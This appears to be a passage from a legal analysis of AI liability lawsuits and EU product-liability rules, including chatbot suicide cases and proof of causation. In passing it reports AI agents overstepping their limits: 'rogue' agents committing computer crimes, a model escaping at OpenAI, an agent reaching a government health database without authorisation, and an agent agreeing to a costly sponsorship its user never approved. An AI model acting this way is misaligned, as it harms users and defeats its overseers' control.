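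The families also claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, as a second basis for liability. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will treat language models as products and expects causation to be decisive.

The estates of a killer and his victim have both sued OpenAI over the same murder-suicide. In August 2025, a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in a California state court in December, and that case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. His estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard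 Seeborg, to pause the case or dismiss it in favour of the state one. He refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve the federal case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

The fastest result came in a stalking case. A woman sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026, saying that her former boyfriend, just released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Her claims included defective design and "negligent entrustment", a tort more often used against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). Four days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers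 his chat logs by 17 April (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account the day before she sued, but the order still helped her because it barred the company from restoring the account before the hearing and let her find out what the man had been planning.

### Automated hiring

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, has gone further than most chatbot cases in settling who can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. He got none of the jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

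Mobley first complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the discrimination laws. It closed his case without acting, which gave him the right to sue, and he did so in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let most of an amended one proceed that July. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. The commission filed a brief supporting Mobley in the lawsuit.

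In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Unlike a class action, a collective action covers only people who opt in. Workday had told the court that its software processed about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period, so the group could be very large even if only a small share of eligible applicants join. Workday denies discriminating, and the ruling did not decide whether its software did. Lin can still break up the group after the evidence has been gathered.

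The case is a good example of general law covering a duty that AI legislation has postponed. The EU's rules for hiring systems will not apply until December 2027, but Mobley is suing under a 1967 US age discrimination statute. It allows him to challenge a practice that disadvantages older applicants even if nobody intended it to.

### The October 2026 suits

OpenAI faced thirteen new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private claimants (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They used the same lawyers and much of the same text, but each sued in its own courts. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, so judges in nine states may now give different answers to the same questions.

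The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They cite the age rating OpenAI gave its app and its pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it did not keep. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent. The states further complain about "rogue" agents, AI systems that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. This is public enforcement against a harm that the EU's AI Act may not cover.

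Four of the private suits came from Tech Justice Law and its partners. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Two others, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT drove adult users into psychosis (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Tech Justice Law expects all three to join the coordinated proceeding. The fifth suit is a proposed class action over children's data.

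The states and the private plaintiffs overlap most in the facts they allege. Both say that OpenAI built a sycophantic, humanlike chatbot to keep people talking, and the states and the proposed class action also challenge its handling of children's data. But a state can win under consumer law by showing that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The Habib family has to prove that ChatGPT caused the death in its case. If the family succeeds, it can recover compensation.

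Private claimants sued before the states did. The Raines sued about ten months before Florida, and Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before that. Their suits may have shown the states which arguments to make. Bernard and Hendrix suggest instead that the August settlement with Meta made the attorneys general more eager to sue.

### Suits over frontier development itself

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze development of their most advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July escape at OpenAI and lists later incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It also quotes the companies' executives on the danger of extinction.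 According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. No court had ruled on the case when that article appeared.

A state court need not apply the federal rule on standing, but the Unfair Competition Law has its own requirement that plaintiffs have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Choosing this law may therefore let the nonprofits sue where most individuals could not. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry that legislators have chosen to regulate by requiring frameworks and incident reports.

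Customers have also sued over the opposite complaint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that in September, subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which they said made their subscriptions less valuable. A regulator could weigh the two demands together, but each of these courts will consider only its own case.

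No known ruling in a private suit has yet decided whether a frontier developer assessed its risks properly, followed its safety framework or reported an incident on time, which are the central duties in the new AI laws. The nonprofits' case comes closest in subject, but a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still be doing what the nonprofits want stopped.

### How long the cases take

The table measures each leading case from the harm to the latest known stage.

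| Case | From harm to suit | From suit to first ruling on the claims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 8 months | 7 months | Settled 23 months after the death; terms private |
| Raine v. OpenAI | 4 months | None known after 15 months | Pending |
| Adams estate v. OpenAI | 4 months | None known after about 12 months | Pending |
| Tumbler Ridge families v. OpenAI | 11 weeks | None known after 7 months | Pending |
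| Florida State University suit | At most 17 months | OpenAI's motion to dismiss filed September 2026 | No final outcome known |
| Stalking victim v. OpenAI | Sued to prevent harm | Emergency order after 4 days | Account locked; chat logs ordered |
| Mobley v. Workday | Over 5 years from the earliest applications | 11 months (dismissed); 17 months (amended complaint allowed) | Collective action approved May 2025; no final outcome known |

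Injured people have sued quickly, in several cases within months. As in the GDPR cases, an urgent order then took days, but claims for damages have taken years or are still pending. AI products also change faster than courts can rule on them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month that Murphy ordered the cases about it to be coordinated, so a verdict would concern a product that most users can no longer choose.

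Lawsuits have led to payouts much faster where a statute sets minimum damages. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, about a year after they sued. Copyright law allows damages of at least $750 for most infringed works without proof of loss, and a judge had certified a class covering hundreds of thousands of books. The frontier safety laws set no similar minimum for injured people.

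### Did companies become safer because people sued?

Character.AI and OpenAI both added protections for young users after families sued them. Other pressures were usually at work at the same time.

| Change | Nearest lawsuit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and a notice after an hour's use, October 2024 | Garcia's suit, the same day | National press coverage |
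| Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s, December 2024 | A suit by Texas families, three days earlier | Investigation by the Texas attorney general |
| OpenAI launches parental controls, including alerts when a teenager seems in acute distress, September 2025 | Raine, five weeks earlier | Warning letter from 44 attorneys general; federal inquiry; Senate hearing |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Garcia, 13 months earlier | SB 243 signed; Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
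| OpenAI begins estimating users' ages to protect minors, January 2026 | Raine, five months earlier | SB 243 in force |
| OpenAI promises to refer more dangerous accounts to the police, February 2026 | Before the Tumbler Ridge families' federal suits | Demands from the Canadian government |

The same-day announcements show mainly that a lawsuit can determine when a company speaks. OpenAI also published a post about helping users in distress on the day the Raines sued, almost certainly too soon to have designed new safeguards in response. The parental controls introduced five weeks later are better evidence that lawsuits work, because the company had time to respond and the Raines had complained about the kind of failure the controls address. But the attorneys general had sent their letter the day before the Raines sued, and a federal inquiry began two weeks after the suit, so the controls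 may also have been a response to government pressure.

Character.AI made the most drastic change, closing its main feature to children. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. That explanation is weak evidence of whether the lawsuits mattered, because a company has good reason not to credit the people suing it. The timing fits official pressure better, since the announcement came a day after senators introduced their bill and a year after Garcia sued.

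In October 2025, Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters after a Reuters investigation and a Senate inquiry, without a prior wrongful-death suit over them. The comparison is rough, but it and OpenAI's promise to Canada suggest that press and political attention might have been enough to get the other companies to act too.

But some of that attention came from the lawsuits. Garcia and Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025, and Garcia campaigned for SB 243. Their suits had publicized detailed accounts of the conversations, which made it harder for companies and legislators to treat the danger as hypothetical. The suits probably made the changes happen sooner, partly by helping create the political pressure, but the timing can't show how much less the companies would have done without them.

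No court ordered any of the changes in the table. SB 243 now requires some protections for minors, such as break reminders, but companies can weaken or withdraw others that they added voluntarily.

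## Can claimants prove that an AI system was defective and caused their harm?

No claimant in the leading chatbot cases has yet had to prove to a jury what happened. At trial, a claimant must show what the system did, that it was defective or the company made it carelessly, and that the defect or carelessness caused the injury.

| What the claimant must prove | What gets in the way |
|---|---|
| What the system did | The company deleted the logs or never kept any; the user ran a downloaded copy that nobody monitored |
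| That it was defective or carelessly made | The company has replaced that version; test results are trade secrets; few experts are independent |
| That this caused the injury | Outputs are partly random, so a safer version might have given the same reply; several firms built the system; a person made the final decision |

The opacity of AI models is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin warned that lawsuits over self-driving cars would turn into expensive examinations of obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan replies that courts judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and that they decide cases about human error without understanding neuroscience. A court can likewise ask what an AI company tested and why it released the model, without working out how the model produced a particular reply.

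### Getting the logs

A complete log of the conversation is usually enough to establish what the system did. Families often start with a partial copy, as Adam Raine's parents did when they found his conversations on his phone. The company may also hold deleted chats, the hidden instructions that steered the model, and scores from any detector that flagged the conversation as dangerous. In American courts, claimants can obtain all of this through discovery, along with internal test results and emails about the release.

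A copyright suit shows that judges can make an AI company keep and hand over users' conversations on a large scale. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted to search them for copied articles. She later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026 despite OpenAI's objection that it invaded users' privacy. A family that wants one relative's logs is asking for much less. But if it wants to prove that the company knew of a pattern of harm, it will need other users' conversations and will face the same objection.

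US judges rarely refuse such a request to protect trade secrets. They normally limit who may read the documents instead. Lost evidence is a bigger problem. In federal court, a judge can tell jurors to assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. A company that routinely deletes chats after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, faces no penalty. A claimant's lawyer should therefore demand early that the company preserve the logs and the model. Some companies keep old models anyway. Anthropic, for example, pledged in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists.

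If a model's weights are free to download, the developer has no logs to hand over. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which open model the attacker used, which gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not identify the manufacturer. The court let them recover damages from the drug's makers according to market share. The case for dividing damages this way is weaker for AI, because the makers had all sold essentially the same drug, whereas one AI model may be far more useful to an attacker than another.

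### Would a safeguard have made a difference?

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the particular thing the company did wrong caused the injury. Gabriel Weil considers this a serious obstacle in AI cases. Even if a developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the claimant must show that the test would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a painkiller with his usual evening drinks. The chatbot tells him he can, and he suffers liver damage. He says the company should have added a safeguard that checks medical answers. His expert obtains the log and a copy of the model, then reruns the conversation 1,000 times without the safeguard and 1,000 times with it, because the model chooses its words partly at random and its replies vary. The number of harmful replies falls from 120 without the safeguard to 30 with it. The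 safeguard would have prevented 90 of every 120 harmful replies, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented the one he received.

He also has to show that the reply led to the injury. He had sometimes taken painkillers after drinking before, so the expert puts the chance that he did so this time because of the reply at 60%. The chance that the missing safeguard caused the injury is then

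0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, or 45%.

American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The man loses by this arithmetic, although he has shown that each link is more likely than not. Allowing for sampling error does not change the result. With 1,000 runs in each group, the 75% could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 83%, and even 83% gives a total just under 50%.

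The calculation is harder when the user has many conversations. Suppose the man asked similar questions on 20 evenings and the same rates applied each time. He would have had a 92% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply without the safeguard and a 46% chance with it. The company could argue that he had almost an even chance of seeing a harmful reply anyway. He could answer that he would have received two or three harmful replies on average without the safeguard and probably none or one with it, and that it was the repetition that persuaded him. Both arguments are likely to come up in the suicide cases, where users talked to the chatbot for months.

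### How courts treat uncertain causes

Courts seldom multiply probabilities like this. Jurors usually answer a single question about causation, such as whether the company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and nobody asks them to estimate the probability of each link. If they think the safeguard would probably have stopped the reply, and that the reply probably led the man to take the pills, they may treat both as facts and find in his favour. Legal scholars have long pointed out that a claimant can therefore win even when the full chain of events probably didn't happen.

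Judges are more used to statistics in cases about drugs and chemicals. Many American courts look for studies in which people exposed to a substance fell ill more than twice as often as others, because the substance then accounts for more than half the illnesses among those exposed. The re-runs show a fourfold difference, which would pass that test for the first link.

Ramakrishnan explains that American courts also relax the rules when strict proof would defeat a whole category of deserving claimants. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, courts in many states presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. If the man sued over a missing warning, that presumption could help with his weaker link, because he would not have to prove how he would have reacted.

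A more generous rule comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, jurors may conclude that the negligence caused it.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be the most useful precedent for cases where logs are missing. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning of this, though the law required one or the other. Nobody saw them drown. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A family suing in California could make the same argument against a company that failed to keep records, particularly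 if a law required them.

Relaxing the rules can make companies pay for harm they didn't cause. Suppose 100 claimants like the man with liver damage each lost $1 million, with a 45% chance in each case that the missing safeguard caused the loss. The company has probably caused about $45 million of harm. It would pay nothing if courts applied the 50% standard strictly, and $100 million if they let every claimant win. Awarding each claimant $450,000 would produce the right total. Some states calculate damages in a similar way for patients who lose a chance of recovery through a doctor's mistake, but courts have mostly confined the idea to medical cases.

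### When a person made the final decision

American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They have made exceptions, mainly where the defendant had a duty to look after the person or had caused an uncontrollable suicidal impulse. The families suing OpenAI will need to fit an exception or persuade courts to create one. If a company's own detector repeatedly flagged a user as suicidal, the company will find it hard to argue that the death was unforeseeable. OpenAI's claim that Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT raises the separate question of whether he would have died anyway.

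Developers also cannot foresee exactly what a model will do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that some scholars think it is enough if the general type of failure was foreseeable. Yao agrees that this can establish a duty of care, but says it does not show how to divide the blame between the user and the developer. Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

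Yao suggests using the log to find where an AI agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. A log of that night would show that he had authorised the agent to contact people but had never approved the payment.

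The method works best when the instructions were clear. Yao concedes that a broad request can be read either way. Experts must also judge whether a careful developer would have made the agent ask before spending money, because a log does not show this.

### Getting expert evidence admitted

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge admits an expert's opinion only if the opinion more likely than not rests on enough data and on reliable methods, properly applied. The company in the painkiller case would attack the re-runs on these grounds. The expert may have tested a later version of the model, or left out its hidden instructions or the memories it had stored about the man. The company could also dispute how someone decided which of the 2,000 replies were harmful. California's state courts, which are hearing the coordinated cases against OpenAI, apply their own rules but also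 exclude speculative opinions.

In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707 that would affect how claimants use AI to prepare such evidence. It would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would need an expert when it came from a person. If the man's lawyers used another model to sort the replies into harmful and harmless ones and presented the totals without calling an expert, they would have to show that the sorting was reliable. The rule should not affect the original chat log, because they would use it only to prove what the chatbot told him.

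Claimants may have difficulty finding an expert. Ramakrishnan suspects that many specialists outside the laboratories still own shares or options from earlier jobs there. Even a claimant who won a court order for all of a laboratory's internal documents could have nobody to explain them to the jury.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a "malfunction doctrine" in negligence cases. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then rule for the claimant but would not have to. Courts could go further and make the developer prove it had been careful.

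Courts already allow similar inferences elsewhere. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, and many states let jurors infer a product defect from an obvious failure. Ramakrishnan offers two tests for AI. A model malfunctions if its behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would meet either test. The advice about painkillers would have to meet the second, and the company would argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes.

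One objection is that claimants would no longer need to investigate how a company makes its safety decisions, so the public would learn less about those decisions. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Claimants would still have a reason to look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, since it can lead to punitive damages.

The doctrine would not prove causation, so the man would still have to show that he took the pills because of the reply. The doctrine is also only a proposal. In Mark Walters's defamation case, the Georgia judge accepted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence of care, even though ChatGPT had falsely accused Walters.

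### The EU's new rules on proof

European claimants will soon get some of this help by statute. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does not require them to prove carelessness. They must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make that easier.

Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. The directive's preamble adds that a company may have to compile new documents from the information it holds, and that courts can protect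 secrets by redacting documents or limiting who attends a hearing. This is a large change in countries such as Germany, where parties have had few ways to obtain each other's documents.

Article 10 lets the court presume a defect or causation in five situations. The company can rebut each presumption.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as required | Defect | It refuses to hand over chat logs |
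| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | A medical system lacks a safeguard required by law |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | Defect | A chatbot urges a user to self-harm |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | A user falls ill after a dosing tool gives the wrong dose |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The claimant would have to explain the inner workings of a model |

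The first presumption is stronger than the American federal rule on lost evidence because it does not depend on the company's intentions. But it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not apply if the company never made a log.

The man with liver damage would have a better chance under these rules. Without them, he might do worse in some European countries than in the United States, because national courts often require a probability well above 50%. Under the last presumption, he needs to show only that the defect was a likely cause. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", so it is unclear whether a court would accept 45%. If he can establish the defect separately, the fourth presumption should help him more. Liver damage is a typical result of bad advice about painkillers and alcohol, so the company would have to prove that he would have taken the pills anyway.

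A victim can also sue more than one firm. If an app company builds its chatbot on another developer's defective model, both can be liable for the full loss and must settle their shares between themselves. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the firms owe the victim, although the victim's own fault can. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

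The directive does not cover several important harms. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. A rejected job applicant cannot claim under it, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A company such as Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is not an individual.

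Developers may also argue that a harmful answer is information, which the preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the old product liability rules for a health tip that told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Claimants can reply that the preamble names AI systems as products, and that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected and harmful behaviour.

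Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may appeal to developers whose models behave in unforeseen ways. But it also takes into account knowledge that emerges while the company still controls the product, so a developer that can still update its model must keep up with new research.

### Old models, new models and updates

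The directive covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, even if they injure someone later. The new presumptions might therefore not apply to a user harmed in spring 2027 by a model released in October 2026.

An older system can still come under the new law, because the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification, whether the change comes from an update or from the system's continued learning. If product-safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A security patch for a model from October would probably not count, but a new ability to spend users' money might, unless the original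 risk assessment anticipated it. A new model released under an old brand name should also fall under the new law, though no court has yet decided this.

Claimants harmed by older products can still rely on the Court of Justice's rulings under the 1985 directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two of them. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group had an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. That reasoning suits AI because thousands of people use identical copies of a model. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case, the court let national courts infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. Claimants harmed by older AI systems may first have to persuade a court that software was a product under the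 old law.

### What if a country is late?

A directive normally works through national legislation, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

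Germany has since adopted the new law. Its parliament passed it on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) expects that German courts will still have to work out when a software error justifies compensation. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. At least four countries are therefore ready, and Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adopting their laws in the summer.

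The national versions differ in ways that affect proof. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so claimants there might get the last presumption by showing ordinary difficulties in proving their case. The directive does not clearly allow this, and the Court of Justice may have to decide. Finland will also continue to deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

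In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant cannot rely on the directive itself against a company, because the Court of Justice ruled in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. An Austrian judge might therefore interpret the country's 1988 product liability law to cover software, although the law defines a product as a physical thing. It would be much harder to read a whole system of disclosure and presumptions into that law.

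If interpretation fails, the claimant can sue the state for the loss its delay caused, under the Court of Justice's 1991 *Francovich* ruling. In this second lawsuit, the claimant must show that a timely law would have changed the outcome. The European Commission can also take action against late countries. In September 2026, it sent formal notices over other overdue directives and gave governments two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Such proceedings put pressure on governments but do not compensate injured people.

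### Can the AI Act's record-keeping duties help already?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Under the new Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule. According to the directive's preamble, this presumption also applies to products that lack a legally required means of logging.

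The presumption depends on a mandatory requirement, however, and the logging duty does not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay left the main duties for the first group of systems unchanged, so companies know what they will have to do. Before the duty applies, a claimant could cite the adopted text, but a court would have no breach from which to presume a defect. Missing logs might still help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult. Many older systems will stay exempt, and most general chatbots are not high-risk.

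Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents. A claimant could ask for those records under Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive, but a court might not treat the duty as a product safety requirement that supports a presumption of defectiveness.

The GDPR also lets users demand copies of their own conversations. It does not protect the data of people who have died, so bereaved families depend on national law to obtain a relative's conversations. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that parents could inherit access to their dead daughter's Facebook account, and the same reasoning could apply to a dead user's conversations with a chatbot.

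### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped claimants who sue for carelessness under national law, including companies and victims of discrimination, who can't claim under the Product Liability Directive. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output.

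In the painkiller example, that presumption would have covered the first link, between the missing safeguard and the reply. The man would still have had to prove that the reply caused his injury. A 60% probability would be enough where courts require more than an even chance, but not where they require near certainty.

Some members of the European Parliament want to revive such rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the question divided the Parliament's centrist majority in an October 2026 debate. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, and that the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on delaying the AI Act's duties, replied that the Act already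 gives the EU a full rulebook. The members did not vote. A few days earlier, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, had interviewed Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left, including how to assign responsibility among the firms that contribute to an AI system.

Neither side's argument quite fits the law. The Product Liability Directive already treats a dangerous AI system much like van Sparrentak's phone charger, at least when it injures a consumer. But Kokalari's rulebook does not give injured people a right to compensation. The stronger case for a new law is that the existing ones leave gaps, including in testing and development, which van Sparrentak also wants it to cover. Under the product rules, a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, so victims of a model that escapes during a test may have to rely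 on national negligence law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

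## How far can the parties choose their court, and does it matter?

The man with liver damage could win in one country and lose in another on the same evidence, because courts differ in how much proof they require. They also differ in whether one claimant can sue for thousands of people, how many documents the company must hand over, and who may pay the lawyers. A developer can release the same model in dozens of countries on one day, so a dispute over it often has several possible courts. Each side looks for the court or country whose law, procedure or judges favour it, which critics call forum shopping.

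### Where Europeans can sue

An EU regulation known as Brussels I determines which member state's courts can hear a civil case. The basic rule, in Article 4, is that claimants sue a company in the country where it is based. This is usually Ireland for OpenAI, Google and Meta, which serve European users through Irish companies. For torts, Article 7(2) also lets claimants sue where the harmful event occurred, which can be either where the company acted or where the damage happened, as the claimant chooses. Consumers with a contract can usually sue at home, as Max Schrems did in Austria.

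The GDPR has its own rule, Article 79, which lets people sue wherever the company has an establishment or in the country where they live. If a company has offices in ten member states, a claimant can therefore sue in any of those ten or in their own country.

Choosing a court does not usually mean choosing the law. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts in most product liability cases apply the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there. A German injured by a chatbot could sue in Amsterdam, but the court would probably apply German rules on damages. Courts follow their own procedure, however, so European claimants mostly choose a court for its rules on group claims and disclosure and for its low costs. They can also compare countries' adoption of the new product liability rules, which has been uneven.

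### Why claims gather in the Netherlands

Since January 2020, the Dutch collective-action law (WAMCA) has let foundations and associations claim damages for a whole group. People who live in the Netherlands belong to the group unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. The organization must also show that the case is closely linked to the Netherlands in one of three ways: most of the group lives there, the events happened there, or the defendant is based there and something else connects the case to the country.

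Suppose a foundation sues a Dublin company over a chatbot that harmed 600,000 Dutch users and 300,000 Belgians. The suit passes the Dutch test because most of the group lives in the Netherlands. But the Belgians suffered their harm in Belgium, so Brussels I probably doesn't give a Dutch court jurisdiction over their tort claims, even if they opt in. The opt-out rule makes it easy to sue on behalf of Dutch residents, but it doesn't make Dutch courts a venue for claims from all over Europe.

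Until recently, it was unclear whether one Dutch court could hear even the claims of all Dutch users. Two foundations sued Apple in Amsterdam, alleging that it overcharged Dutch users through its commission of up to 30% on app sales. Apple replied that the Amsterdam court could at most hear claims over purchases made in Amsterdam. On that view, the country's eleven district courts would each have heard part of the same case.

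The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) rejected Apple's argument in *Stichting Right to Consumer Justice v Apple* (C-34/24). Apple had designed the App Store at issue for the Dutch market, with Dutch text and for accounts registered in the Netherlands, so the court treated the whole country as the place of damage. Any Dutch court with the power to hear such actions can now take the entire case without finding out where each buyer was.

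Scholars disagreed about the ruling. One told Courthouse News that the judges "may have stretched existing EU procedural law" to reach a fair result, and that legislators should rewrite the rules. Xandra Kramer, a law professor in Rotterdam, called the ruling a major step forward, because foundations would otherwise have to bring separate cases across the country. For AI claims, much will depend on how closely a court thinks the product resembles Apple's store. A chatbot sold to Dutch accounts through a Dutch-language service resembles it, but a single worldwide website that answers in any language resembles it less.

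Europe has fewer class actions than the talk of mass litigation suggests. CMS's *European Class Action Report 2025* (2025) counted 135 filed in 2023 and 97 in 2024. The Global Legal Post's *Volume of European class actions continues to grow*, which summarises an earlier edition, put the United Kingdom first, followed by Portugal with 23% of claims, the Netherlands with 18%, Germany with 8%, Poland with 6% and Italy with 4%. The UK's lead is of little use to people harmed by AI because, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains, its opt-out procedure covers only competition law.

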